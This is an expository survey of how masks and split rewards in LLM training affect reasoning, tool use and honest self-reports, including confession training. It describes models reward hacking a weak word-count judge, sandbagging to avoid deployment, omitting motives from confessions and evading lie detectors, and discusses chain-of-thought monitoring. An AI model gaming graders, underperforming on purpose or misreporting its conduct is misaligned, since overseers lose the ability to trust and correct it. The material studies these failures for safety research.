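Supervised fine-tuning allows the same mask. In ordinary reasoning distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce both the reasoning and the answers of a larger "teacher". Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *EKLAV*, kept the teacher's reasoning in the training text but trained the student only on the answer. Their loss is:

L = −(1/|M|) · Σₜ log π(yₜ | hₜ), summed over the positions t in M

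M is the set of positions whose mask is 1, and |M| is its size. Ordinary distillation includes both the reasoning and the answer in M. EKLAV includes only the answer, so the student learns to give the right answer with the teacher's reasoning in its context, without having to imitate that reasoning. At test time, the student no longer has the teacher's text and writes its own reasoning before it answers.

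The tasks are forms of reranking, in which a model sorts search results by relevance. For text passages, the student judges one passage at a time as "true" (relevant) or "false". EKLAV moves the first half of the teacher's reasoning into the prompt as a hint, after removing sentences that give away the verdict. The second half stays in the response with a mask of 0, so the loss covers only the final verdict. For tables, EKLAV puts all of the teacher's reasoning in the prompt and trains the student on the ranking.

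With all four models that Singh and colleagues tried, EKLAV beat ordinary distillation on passages by 2.2 to 3.1 points on a 100-point ranking score. One further run, on Qwen3-8B, shows that little of this gain came from the mask.

| Training method | Where the teacher's reasoning sits | What the loss covers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | Response | Reasoning and answer | 31.51 |
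| Mask only | Response | Answer | 30.33 |
| EKLAV | Half as a filtered hint in the prompt, half in the response | Answer | 34.24 |

Masking the reasoning and changing nothing else lowered the score by 1.2 points. The score improved only when part of the reasoning was moved into the prompt.

The results on tables were mixed. On four benchmarks from outside the training data, EKLAV scored three points higher than ordinary distillation on average. Part of that lead arose because ordinary distillation more often produced rankings that the software couldn't read, which scored zero. On four benchmarks closer to the training data, EKLAV led by one point. Doubling the output limit for only the student trained with ordinary distillation put it about half a point ahead of EKLAV.

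EKLAV did worse on mathematics, with lower accuracy in 23 of 29 exploratory comparisons and an average drop of 5.9 percentage points. It also lost on a theorem-finding task, where Singh and colleagues suggest that a teacher's proofs may contain procedures worth imitating directly. This is consistent with the missing term in the gradient, because a loss that excludes the reasoning leaves out what is most useful to learn when a task depends on knowing how to reason.

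When the loss covers only the answer, the student can also lower it by finding the answer in the teacher's reasoning instead of working it out. The teacher's table reasoning usually ends by stating the ranking, and the masked half of its passage reasoning can contain the verdict. At the start of the second pass through the data, EKLAV's training loss fell about tenfold while its loss on held-out examples barely changed, which suggests that the student was memorizing answers.

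EKLAV's loss covered no reasoning tokens, but its students still reasoned differently from those trained by ordinary distillation. On 899 matched passages, their reasoning averaged 198 words, compared with 312 after ordinary distillation. They typically gave a verdict 85 per cent of the way through, compared with 37 per cent, and reversed it in 5 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent.

Singh and colleagues also measured how well the tables mentioned in the reasoning predicted the table that the model ranked first. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, the untrained model scored 0.373. The score fell to 0.317 after training on answers alone, 0.264 after EKLAV and 0.144 after ordinary distillation. On this measure, imitating a teacher's reasoning weakened the link between the model's own reasoning and its choice the most. Masking prevented some of that loss, though such a correlation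 can't show that the reasoning caused the choice.

Other work goes further and trains the student to do without the reasoning. *Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of one model. The teacher copy receives a finished chain of thought, and the student copy learns to match the teacher's predictions without it. "Masking" here means hiding text from the student, not dropping terms from the loss. With all of the reasoning hidden, a 4-billion-parameter student reached about 92 per cent on grade-school maths, close to the teacher's 94, with an eighth of the tokens. On graph colouring, where a solver must give connected points different colours, the same training cut the student's accuracy from 29 per cent to 12, while the teacher scored 92. When only 30 to 70 per cent of the reasoning was hidden, students beat the teacher by 4 to 5 points. So a model can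 absorb some reasoning into its weights, but on harder problems it still needs to write much of it down. This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' argument that models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks.

Masking can preserve a model's reasoning during fine-tuning. Many companies adapt a reasoning model to their own work with examples that contain only questions and answers. If the software formats each example with an empty thinking block, an ordinary loss trains the model to leave the block empty. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions without reasoning. The models soon began to skip their reasoning, even where they still answered well, so a developer who checked only the answers could miss the change. Masking the places where the reasoning was missing prevented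 much of this collapse, because training no longer taught the models to omit it. Twist and colleagues checked only whether the reasoning was present and complete, not whether it was accurate.

### Masking the answer instead

The reverse mask assigns 0 to the answer tokens and 1 to the reasoning tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* calls its version outcome-masked GRPO and uses it to train models on problems without reference answers.

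A common substitute for correct answers is majority voting, in which the software samples several attempts at a problem and rewards those that give the most common answer. This works for a while and then often collapses. In one run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, nearly every answer became "1", although only about 2.4 per cent of the correct answers were 1. The reward rose almost to its maximum of 2 while accuracy fell from 44 to 2.4 per cent.

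The collapse reinforces itself. If "1" happens to get a few votes, the update makes "1" more likely, even on other problems, because the same weights produce every answer. It then gets more votes. Once all the attempts agree, every advantage is zero, so training can't reverse the collapse. Changing the answer is also the way to reach agreement with the least KL penalty, because it takes only a few tokens, whereas rewriting the whole chain of thought would incur a large penalty.

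Outcome-masked GRPO takes away this shortcut. For G attempts at a problem, its basic form is:

rᵢ = (share of the G answers that match answer i) + fᵢ

g = (1/G) · Σᵢ Σₜ mᵢₜ · Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢₜ | hᵢₜ)

- fᵢ is 1 if attempt i puts its answer in the required box, and 0 otherwise.
- Aᵢ is the usual GRPO advantage, calculated from these rewards.
- mᵢₜ is 0 for the tokens inside the answer box and 1 for everything else the model wrote.

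Suppose five of eight attempts answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 9. If all eight use the box, their rewards are 1.625, 1.25 and 1.125. The attempts that answered 12 are above average, so the update makes the reasoning that led to 12 more likely, but it doesn't directly raise the probability of the token "12". The method's main formula masks only the reward, while its mathematical analysis also masks the KL penalty on the answer. The full method also shows the model pairs of its own solutions, asks for a short final answer for each pair, and adds these answers to the vote.

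The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks in maths, coding, instruction-following and general knowledge.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.96 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Majority voting | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Outcome-masked GRPO without the mask | 34.20 | 30.68 | 42.15 |
| Outcome-masked GRPO | 35.19 | 31.21 | 43.25 |
| Reward from correct answers | 35.55 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

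The mask adds between half a point and 1.1 points, and the full method comes within 0.7 points of training on correct answers. The more important benefit is stability, which the table understates because it uses the best checkpoint for methods that later collapsed. Without the mask, training collapsed again. A partial mask that gave the answer tokens a quarter of the reward gradient also kept training stable, but training got gradually worse at half and collapsed quickly at three quarters. The effect also held outside maths. On open-ended writing, with a reward for confident answers, the unmasked model learned to reply to nearly everything with three dots, while the masked one kept writing.

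Masking the answer also seems to have made answers more consistent with the reasoning. On competition maths problems, the reasoning supported the answer in 80 per cent of cases after training with the answer masked, compared with 50 per cent after training by majority voting. One model trained by majority voting solved an equation correctly in its reasoning and then reported a different result. In De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' experiment, where only the answer received reward, the overlap between thinking and answer fell. The studies use different measures and tasks, but both are consistent with the idea that rewarding answer tokens directly lets a model improve its answers without relying on its reasoning.

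That makes outcome masking attractive to anyone who wants the reasoning to contribute to the answer, but it aims to direct reward at the reasoning rather than shield it. All of the reward's direct effect falls on the chain of thought and the formatting around the answer. As with any blind grader, the update doesn't penalize the model for admitting a shortcut, but it does reinforce plans for a successful cheat. *Don't Peek at the Answer* evaluates accuracy, stability and reasoning quality, but does not test whether a monitor could detect misbehaviour from what the trained models write.

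## Giving reasoning, tool calls and answers separate rewards

A developer who has several rewards can use masks to direct each one to a different part of the output. With *split rewards*, the software scores each quality separately, calculates an advantage from each set of scores, and applies that advantage only to the tokens its mask selects. For a task reward and a reward for the answer's style, the update is:

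g = Σₜ (uₜ · A_task + vₜ · A_style) · ∇ log π(yₜ | hₜ)

- A_task and A_style are the advantages from the two rewards.
- uₜ and vₜ are their masks. A token can have a 1 in either mask, in both or in neither.

### Four attempts at one question

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question. One grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A second grader reads only the answer's wording and subtracts 1 if it breaks a style rule. To keep the numbers simple, each advantage below is the reward minus the group's mean, not divided by the standard deviation.

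| Attempt | Task reward | Style penalty | Advantage from the sum | Task advantage | Style advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

If the software adds the rewards before computing advantages, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. The reasoning in attempt 1 led to the right answer, but it gets no reinforcement because the answer lost a point for its wording. The reasoning in attempt 4 led to a wrong answer and gets no correction.

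With split rewards, the reasoning receives only the task advantages: +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. A penalty on the answer's wording no longer directly affects the update to the reasoning tokens. The answer can still receive both the task and penalty advantages. These add up to the advantage computed from the summed reward, so the answer's tokens get the same update as before.

The effect over many attempts depends on whether the reasoning influences the style. With summed rewards, the average push on a chain of thought c has two parts:

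average push on c = [(V_task(c) − b_task) + (V_style(c) − b_style)] · ∇ log π(c | q)

Here V and b are again the expected reward after c and the baseline, but defined separately for each reward. Splitting the rewards removes the style part. If the reasoning has no influence on style, that part averages to zero and splitting only removes noise. But suppose that when the model admits in its reasoning that it guessed, it also tends to admit this in the answer, and the style rule penalizes such admissions. The summed reward then trains the model away from candid reasoning, even though neither grader reads the reasoning. Splitting the rewards removes that pressure, but it also means the style reward can't directly teach the model to plan a better-worded answer.

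### Separating tool use from the final reply

*SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu et al., 2026) compares summed and split rewards for agents that call tools and then reply to a user. In one of its examples, a user asks where an order is, and the model requests the order's history instead of its status. The history happens to contain the answer, so the reply is correct, and a summed reward can reinforce the wrong call. In another, the model fetches the right order and refund policy but misreads the policy, so a summed reward can penalize two correct calls.

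Their software assigns one advantage to the reply and another to everything before it, including the reasoning between tool calls. A program scores the calls by comparing them with reference calls, and a language model scores the reply using the question, the tool results and the reply itself. Neither grader is given the reasoning. The table gives averages over three training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model.

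| Test | Summed rewards | Split rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks like those in training | 76.6% | 79.1% |
| Single calls to unfamiliar tools | 68.4% | 69.8% |
| Conversations in which agent and user both act | 31.9% | 41.0% |

On the conversations, the gain was 1.1 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 10.0 for one with 8 billion. The split version also normalizes each reward separately, so the comparison changes two things at once. In a control experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the reply's reward off the earlier tokens accounted for 5.5 points of improvement on the conversations.

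In Zhan and colleagues' training curves, models with summed rewards also settled on longer sequences of tool calls without succeeding more often. The researchers think these models may have padded their work to earn a better score for the reply. If so, a reward for one span changed behavior in another, but the curves come from single runs.

The quality of the rewards can matter far more than which tokens receive them. Zhan and colleagues also tested ToolPO, an older method that gives tool tokens both an overall outcome reward and a local reward. It succeeded on 20 per cent of the held-out tasks when a language model judged the outcome, and on 77 per cent when a program checked the outcome against the reference calls.

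Giving each part its own reward guarantees only that the answer's reward doesn't enter the gradient terms for the reasoning and tool-call tokens in the current update. Because the same weights produce all three parts, rewarding the answer can still change the reasoning and tool calls over later updates.

### MCPDisCo and gradient surgery

MCPDisCo, from October 2026, separates the reasoning from the actions, so it is more directly relevant to the chain of thought. Du and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on about 8,000 examples. It had access to 527 tools on 70 servers through the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside services. At each step, the model reasons, then either searches for a tool, calls one, or gives its final answer.

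The reasoning reward has two main parts. The first is the share of words in the reasoning that are keywords, which a program extracts from the user's request. The second is half of a coherence score, which measures how similar each sentence is in meaning to the next. The action reward depends on whether a call has valid syntax and matches a reference call, with a modest bonus for a well-formed final answer. Non-overlapping masks apply only the reasoning advantage to reasoning tokens and only the action advantage to tool searches, calls and the final answer.

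These rewards still produce two gradients for one set of weights. Call them g_R for reasoning and g_T for actions. If the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, their dot product is negative, and a small step that improves one objective sets the other back. *Gradient surgery* then removes the opposing component from each:

g_R′ = g_R − (g_R · g_T / |g_T|²) · g_T

g_T′ = g_T − (g_T · g_R / |g_R|²) · g_R

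The optimizer uses g_R′ + g_T′. If the dot product is zero or positive, surgery leaves both gradients alone.

Suppose a network has two weights, g_R is (1, 0) and g_T is (−1, 1). The plain sum of the gradients is (0, 1), which leaves the first weight unchanged and so makes no progress on reasoning. Surgery changes the two gradients to (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), which sum to (0.5, 1.5). This step improves reasoning and improves actions as much as the plain sum would.

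Du and colleagues tested four versions of the model on 95 everyday tasks, such as office work and travel planning.

| Version | Success rate | Tasks solved | Average reasoning tokens | Average tool steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 15.79% | 15 | 1,762 | 8.5 |
| Masks without surgery | 22.11% | 21 | 2,072 | 11.5 |
| No masks | 24.21% | 23 | 2,155 | 10.7 |
| Masks and surgery | 26.32% | 25 | 1,664 | 13.3 |

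The version without masks, which Du and colleagues also call their summed-reward baseline, solved two more tasks than the version with masks alone, and the full method solved two more than that. These differences are too small to rank the three trained versions, because each result comes from a single run and, with 95 tasks, the standard error of each success rate is about four percentage points. The improvement over the untuned model is larger, but half of the ten additional tasks came from travel, a category with only 12 tasks. The full method solved 2 of the 15 lifestyle tasks, compared with 6 for the version without masks.

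The gradient measurements are also inconclusive. In all three trained versions, the angle between the reasoning and action gradients stayed near 90 degrees. The summed reward produced the largest single shift into conflict, and by the end of the measured period both versions with masks had accumulated less conflict than it had. The full method, which adds surgery to the masks, had accumulated less conflict than masks alone for much of the period but finished with more. Du and colleagues caution that surgery could still be working as designed if the curves record the gradients before surgery, because removing a conflict from one update doesn't prevent the next conflict.

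With the full method, the model solved 25 tasks with reasoning on and 16 with it off, while the untuned model solved 15 and 14 respectively. The gain therefore depended almost entirely on the model writing out its reasoning, which is a good sign for anyone who wants to monitor it. But a model can depend on written reasoning that omits some of its motives, and nobody tested whether a monitor could detect misbehaviour from these chains of thought.

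The reasoning reward also puts direct pressure on the reasoning, since it depends on what the reasoning says. In the bridge example, the keywords would probably include "Sydney Harbour Bridge" and "opened". If the reasoning includes a remark that a guess might pass, that remark contains neither keyword, so leaving it out raises the share of keywords. Du and colleagues wanted a more capable agent, and they note that keywords and coherence don't verify the logic of the reasoning. Their experiment shows that a small agent can improve while its reasoning and actions receive separate rewards. It is not evidence that separate rewards keep the reasoning honest, and their reasoning reward could make it less honest. A developer who wanted to protect the reasoning could keep the same masks but give the reasoning only the task reward, or no reward.

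### Do reasoning and tool use interfere?

MCPDisCo's design is based on the idea that learning to reason and learning to use tools can interfere with each other. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, had tested this idea with gradient masks. They trained three versions of one base model: one updated only on its reasoning tokens, one only on its tool-call tokens, and one on both. All three received the same single reward for a correct final answer. They then estimated each model's chance of success, s, by sampling 50 answers to each question.

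Their full method uses six models, including two that combine separately trained models when answering. The interaction between reasoning and tool use depends on only four of them:

interaction = z(both) − z(reasoning only) − z(tools only) + z(untrained), where z = log(s / (1 − s))

A negative value means that training both together produced a smaller gain than the sum of the two separate gains. Suppose the untrained model answers a question correctly 20 per cent of the time, the reasoning-only model 50 per cent and the tools-only model 40 per cent. If the gains added up on this scale, the jointly trained model would reach 73 per cent. If it reaches 60 per cent instead, the interaction is −0.58.

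The interaction was negative for most questions, across several datasets and models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues call this interference, but a negative value doesn't mean that joint training did harm, since the 60 per cent in the example is still higher than either specialized model's score. The gains might also overlap because both kinds of training teach some of the same things, such as the answer format. The negative values were concentrated on questions that each specialized model already answered well, which also fits that explanation.

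Their second experiment provides stronger evidence. They froze the original weights and trained two small sets of additional weights, called adapters, one for the tool calls and one for everything else the model wrote. Compared with ordinary joint training, this raised average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks from 33.6 to 39.9 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 39.6 to 42.0 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter one. For a 14-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs and four benchmarks, accuracy rose from 48.0 to 49.7 per cent. On six tests of writing database queries, the average rose from 71.6 to 73.1.

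A single adapter with the same total capacity did about as well as ordinary training, so the extra weights don't explain the gain. This is evidence for separating weights, but because every token still received the same reward, it doesn't show whether separating rewards would help.

All three studies measured roughly the same angle between gradients but interpreted it differently. Li and colleagues found that reasoning and tool-use gradients were nearly at right angles, while gradients of the same kind from different transcripts pointed in similar directions. They concluded that joint training has to compromise between reasoning and tool use. Zhan and colleagues found cosines between −0.03 and 0.08 (zero is a right angle) on a 3-billion-parameter model, and concluded that the problem came more from the size of the advantages than from the direction of the gradients. Du and colleagues counted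 only angles above 90 degrees as conflict.

The geometry supports the last interpretation. At exactly 90 degrees, a sufficiently small step for one objective barely changes the other, and unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular anyway. A right angle is only limited reassurance for monitoring, because it describes the objectives at one moment in training. An update for the actions can also change the reasoning in ways that the reasoning objective doesn't measure.

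### Rewards that do not divide cleanly

The reward for one span can depend on the content of another. In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve a maths problem and then state their confidence, q, as a number between 0 and 1. The solution receives a reward of 1 if it is correct. The confidence receives a reward of log q if the solution is correct and log(1 − q) if it is wrong, so the best policy for that reward alone is to report the true probability of being right.

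When the researchers added the two rewards together, training often taught the model to refuse. It wrote that it couldn't determine the answer and reported a confidence of 0.001. The arithmetic shows why. If an attempt has probability p of being correct and the model reports p truthfully, its expected total is:

p + p · log p + (1 − p) · log(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, an honest attempt gets an expected reward of about −0.19, while refusing with a confidence near zero gets about 0. An honest attempt gets a higher reward than refusing only when p is above roughly 0.65. With split rewards, the solution's tokens receive only the correctness reward, so refusing never gets a higher reward than trying. Pavlenko and colleagues saw no sign of this reward hacking in the split version, and their 7-billion-parameter model solved 76.7 per cent of a set of competition problems.

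A better-designed sum can also avoid the trap. If the confidence penalty is the squared error, (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the expected total for an honest attempt is p², which is never negative. With that penalty, summed and split rewards scored 75.0 and 75.1 per cent on the same problems.

Splitting the reward makes it harder to decide what to compare a later span with. Suppose a model reports 0.8 confidence after every solution and half of its solutions are correct. The squared error is 0.04 after a correct solution and 0.64 after a wrong one. Relative to the group's mean, these identical reports get advantages of +0.30 and −0.30 because the solutions before them differed. Pavlenko and colleagues therefore compare each report only with reports that follow solutions of the same correctness. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the average gap between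 confidence and accuracy was 3.0 percentage points with this method and 6.9 with the ordinary group mean. The method needs enough correct and incorrect solutions in each group to give a reliable average.

A reward for a correct final answer is harder to divide, since the answer depends on the reasoning, the query and how well the model read the result. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) uses a second network to predict the final reward at each boundary between segments, and credits each segment with the change in that prediction. In the bridge example, the prediction might start at 0.75 and rise to 0.90 after the model plans and searches. If the answer is then correct, the search gets +0.15 and the answer gets +0.10, which add up to the total rise from 0.75 to 1.

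This divides the credit for one reward among the spans, but that reward still affects every span. If the final reward includes a penalty for the answer's wording, the second network learns to predict the penalty, and training on its predictions pushes the reasoning to avoid the penalty too.

Rewards are easier to separate when they concern narrow actions. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) calculates separate advantages for adding evidence, dropping it, linking it and answering. The same transcript can then receive a negative advantage for adding bad evidence and a positive one for removing evidence later. *ADaPT* (2026) applies one reward only to the single token that the model uses to start thinking at length. Applying that reward to the whole output would penalize long reasoning that was correct.

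All of these methods rely on software to find where each span begins and ends. Zhan and colleagues treat everything the model writes after the last tool result as the reply, so any reasoning there receives the reply's reward. If the model calls no tool, its entire output receives that reward. Li and colleagues make each tag a single token so that the model can't write half a tag and disrupt the routing of rewards. Code written inline with ordinary text has no such clear boundary, and Zhan and colleagues think separating it would require a trained segmenter. Pavlenko and colleagues warn that incorrect boundaries could bring back the interference that separate rewards were meant to remove.

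The model writes the tags itself, so training can also change which text falls inside them. If reasoning moves into the visible answer, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, it would receive the answer's rewards, including any style penalty. In MCPDisCo, a thought written inside a tool call's arguments would receive the action reward. A developer using split rewards would need to check during training that the reasoning stays inside its intended span.

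## Self-reports rewarded only for honesty

Split rewards also let a developer add a span that only reports on the others. After the model answers, the developer sends another message asking it to describe its conduct, and a second grader scores that report only for honesty. OpenAI calls the report a *confession*. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare it to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in. The model keeps whatever reward its answer earned, even by cheating, and receives a second reward for admitting it.

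OpenAI's confessions have a fixed structure. The model first lists the objectives a good answer should have met and explains whether its answer met each one. It then lists any uncertainties, safety issues and judgement calls that came up.

### Which reward updates which span

A small independent reproduction of the method, on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, used these masks:

| Span | Task reward | Honesty reward |
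|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | 1 | 0 |
| Answer | 1 | 0 |
| Request for a report | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning before the report | 0 | 1 |
| Report | 0 | 1 |

The update is then a sum of two separate parts:

g = A_task · Σ ∇ log π(reasoning and answer) + A_honesty · Σ ∇ log π(reasoning and report)

The two columns contain zeros for different reasons. The model writes the report after the answer, so the report cannot affect the answer's score, and masking the report's tokens removes only noise.

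The zeros in the honesty column for the first reasoning and the answer remove part of the gradient. How a model does a task affects how easily it can describe what it did, so an honesty reward that reached the answer would favour behaviour that is easy to describe. That might discourage cheating, but also attempts at hard problems where the model can't tell whether it succeeded. With the mask, the honesty reward doesn't directly train the answer. Barak and colleagues accept this and describe confessions as a way to report misalignment after it happens, not to prevent it.

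### The path of least resistance

A model that can fool the answer's grader can presumably fool the report's grader too. Barak and colleagues don't dispute this, but they hypothesize that lying is usually a harder way to earn the report's reward than being honest.

In their example, a model faces a difficult programming problem. An honest solution has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests, and a hack has a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader. If success earns 1, the honest attempt is worth 0.1 on average and the hack 0.5, so training favours the hack. The report presents a different choice. Let h be the probability that the second grader accepts a truthful admission, and d the probability that it accepts a denial. Training favours admission when:

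h > d

Suppose the grader still accepts half of the denials but accepts 90 per cent of the admissions. In a group of eight reports on hacked solutions, with four admissions and four denials, the average reward is 0.7. The admissions get an average advantage of +0.2 and the denials get −0.2. So a grader that accepts many false denials can still train honesty, provided it accepts truthful admissions more often.

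Barak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a high h. First, a model that cheated on purpose can explain how, which is much easier than solving the original problem. Second, checking one specific admission takes the grader less work than searching a whole answer for faults. On this account, the most blatant misbehaviour should be the easiest to confess. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that failures to confess were more common when models were confused than when they had misbehaved intentionally.

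The argument depends on keeping the rewards separate. If the developer took back the answer's reward after every admission and applied the total to every token, admitting a successful hack would earn 0 + 0.9 = 0.9, less than the 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for denying it. A similar problem can arise when a lie detector feeds into the main reward. *Avoiding AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that training with an imperfect detector can produce either honesty or evasion. In its GRPO runs, deceptive responses that the detector missed received the highest reward. A successful lie in a confession earns no more than an accepted truth, which removes the extra reward for undetected deception, but the incentive to confess honestly still depends on whether h is greater than d.

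Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a comparison of this kind, although their models gave a single answer and no separate report. In their coding task, the model calls a program correct or buggy. "Correct" always earns a fixed reward, even if the program has a bug. "Buggy" earns a reward only if the model also supplies an input on which the program fails. The model should stay honest about buggy programs if the reward for "buggy", multiplied by the model's success rate at finding such inputs, is greater than the reward for "correct".

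It did, across seven combinations of models and tasks that also included logic puzzles and school maths. No run that started with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which Bottman and Oblomkov define as honesty of 20 per cent or less, though some runs dipped first. Runs that started just below 1 could also recover, because the models got better at producing proof. On one logic task, all four runs that started at 0.95 recovered. When the researchers instead rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start, all four runs collapsed. In OpenAI's argument, this means h and d can both change during training, so a grader that responds to evidence can do more to keep a model honest than its initial accuracy would suggest.

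Bottman and Oblomkov also found that the reward for the honest verdict can be too large. At a ratio of 3, their two coding models learned to call correct programs buggy. After 100 training steps, the share of correct programs they recognised had fallen from 80 to 45 per cent for one model and from 74 to 52 per cent for the other. A reward that favoured admissions over equally honest reports of good conduct could presumably teach a model to confess to things it hadn't done. The largest model in the study had 3.8 billion parameters, and most of the thresholds are based on a few runs.

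### A judge that couldn't count

OpenAI tested its hypothesis by deliberately using a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for every sentence, and this grader was bad at counting. The model being trained learned to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, regardless of the sentence's actual length.

In one example, the user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate, but it still labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)". In its confession, it reported that it had fully met the request to describe the sport but had failed on the word counts despite annotating each sentence.

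As the hack spread, the judge caught a falling share of the answers with wrong counts, while the accuracy of the confessions about those answers rose to nearly 100 per cent. Barak and colleagues think the judge couldn't find the failures unaided but could confirm them once a confession had pointed them out.

This is the best evidence for the path-of-least-resistance argument, because the same judge became less reliable on one span while training accurate reports on another. But OpenAI didn't run the same training without the honesty reward, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from that reward. The task also suits the argument, because a miscounted sentence is visible and even a weak judge can check it.

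The independent reproduction ran for 100 training steps and tested five checkpoints on 64 new samples each. Qwen3-8B never used the bracket trick on its own, so the prompt told it to state each sentence's word count. The rate at which it wrote the requested count instead of the true one fell only from 95 to 81 per cent over training. The share of answers that met every word count rose from 5 to 10 per cent. The reports became more truthful, and the weak judge of the answers became slightly easier to fool.

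The pattern matches OpenAI's, but the reproduction doesn't test the central claim. A program scored the reports by counting the words, so a false report couldn't earn reward by being persuasive. The hack also came from the prompt rather than from training, and the model may have written the wrong numbers out of confusion. An attempt to produce a learned hack in competitive programming failed because the model would cheat on hard problems only if its training examples wrote the trigger into its reasoning. Those examples would have spelled out the intent that the confession was supposed to reveal.

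Many of the false reports were careless. Most of the errors disappeared when a stronger request required the model to number every word before reporting, and larger models did more of this checking unprompted. Honest reports remained about as common when the system prompt mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers, or warned that failed answers would count against the model. But an explicit order to claim full compliance cut honest reports to about 3 per cent. With 64 samples, a measured rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about six percentage points, so small differences between these conditions are weak evidence of a real effect.

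### More honest, or more thorough?

Outside the word-count task, OpenAI compared confessions before and after a newer round of training, on evaluations unlike the training tasks. Each evaluation defined a particular kind of bad behaviour. A separate judge then sorted the confessions by whether they:

- listed the behaviour as the reason an objective failed,
- mentioned it elsewhere,
- were unsure whether it had happened,
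- left it out, or
- denied it.

Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even before training it rarely confessed to faults it had not committed. When it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to say that its behaviour had caused an objective to fail, and less likely to say it was unsure. The gains varied a good deal between evaluations.

Results appeared to get worse on *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on a test. The model had been told that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent. Barak and colleagues read the failed confessions and found that most were borderline. In these, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the threshold. This omission may be more serious than the scoring quirk they take it to be, because motive separates sandbagging from ordinary error.

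A researcher at Anthropic whose group had tried similar methods read OpenAI's results more sceptically. Self-report training could work by correcting a model that would otherwise lie, or by creating a channel in which the model is honest even if it lies elsewhere. The Anthropic group had evidence for the first mechanism. Training on ordinary questions about the model's own conduct raised honesty from 27 to 52 per cent, averaged over five unfamiliar settings, three of which used models trained to lie. The group had less success with the second. When it reserved a tagged block for honest statements and trained only honest text inside it, the models told the same lies in the block as outside it.

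OpenAI's model already confessed fairly well before confession training, and OpenAI found no intentional omissions in its confessions. There may have been little lying to correct, so training may have made the confessions more thorough without making the model more honest. OpenAI's researchers conceded that this might be true, but pointed out that the evaluation judge had different instructions from the training judge, so the model probably hadn't just learned the training judge's preferences. They also cited the word-count experiment, where hacking arose naturally and the reports improved anyway. The Anthropic researcher doubted that the reports would have become less honest there without confession training. The missing comparison run would help settle this, as would an evaluation in which the model lies in its confessions before confession training.

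It may also matter whose mistakes a model learns to report. Chaurasia, Tan and Li studied *self-report fine-tuning*, a supervised method that trains a model on conversations in which the assistant answers a question, sometimes wrongly, and then admits or denies having lied. They trained GPT-4.1 either on wrong answers it never gives or on its own mistakes. They then gave the models answers to defend, told them to conceal any error, and measured how much more often they confessed to lying when the answer was wrong than when it was correct. The difference was 48 percentage points after training on wrong answers the model never gives, but only 5 after training on its own mistakes, the same as with no training.

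The successful version gave wrong answers to 48 per cent of new factual questions that the original model had answered correctly, compared with 11 per cent for the version trained on its own mistakes and 9 per cent for the original model when tested again. The training loss covered the false answers as well as the admissions, so the model learned both. Leaving the false answers out of training made the method ineffective. Confession training avoids teaching false answers because it uses the model's own answers, but that makes it resemble the version that transferred poorly. The comparison is only suggestive, since Chaurasia and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on one model, mostly with a single random seed.

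### Rewarding belief through a judge

An honest report states what the model believes. A judge can't see beliefs, so it rewards reports that it considers true. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make this difference exact. Suppose someone asks a model about an unknown fact Y:

honest answer = the y with the highest P(Y = y | what the model observes), using the model's beliefs

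rewarded answer = the y with the highest P(Y = y | what the judge observes), using the judge's beliefs

Friedl and colleagues call a model that always gives the second answer an *evaluation simulator*. During training, an honest model and a simulator may behave identically. For example, if engineers label only code they fully understand, a model that reports whether code works and one that predicts the engineers' verdict will give the same labels. Their labels will differ when code has a bug too subtle for the engineers to find.

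The paper proves that if the judge makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every optimal model is a simulator. It also proves that if the judge makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either kind of model, as long as the method does not favor one model over another that performs equally well. The proofs assume that the models respond optimally to every change in their environment, that they describe the world with the same variables as their developers, and that questions are unambiguous.

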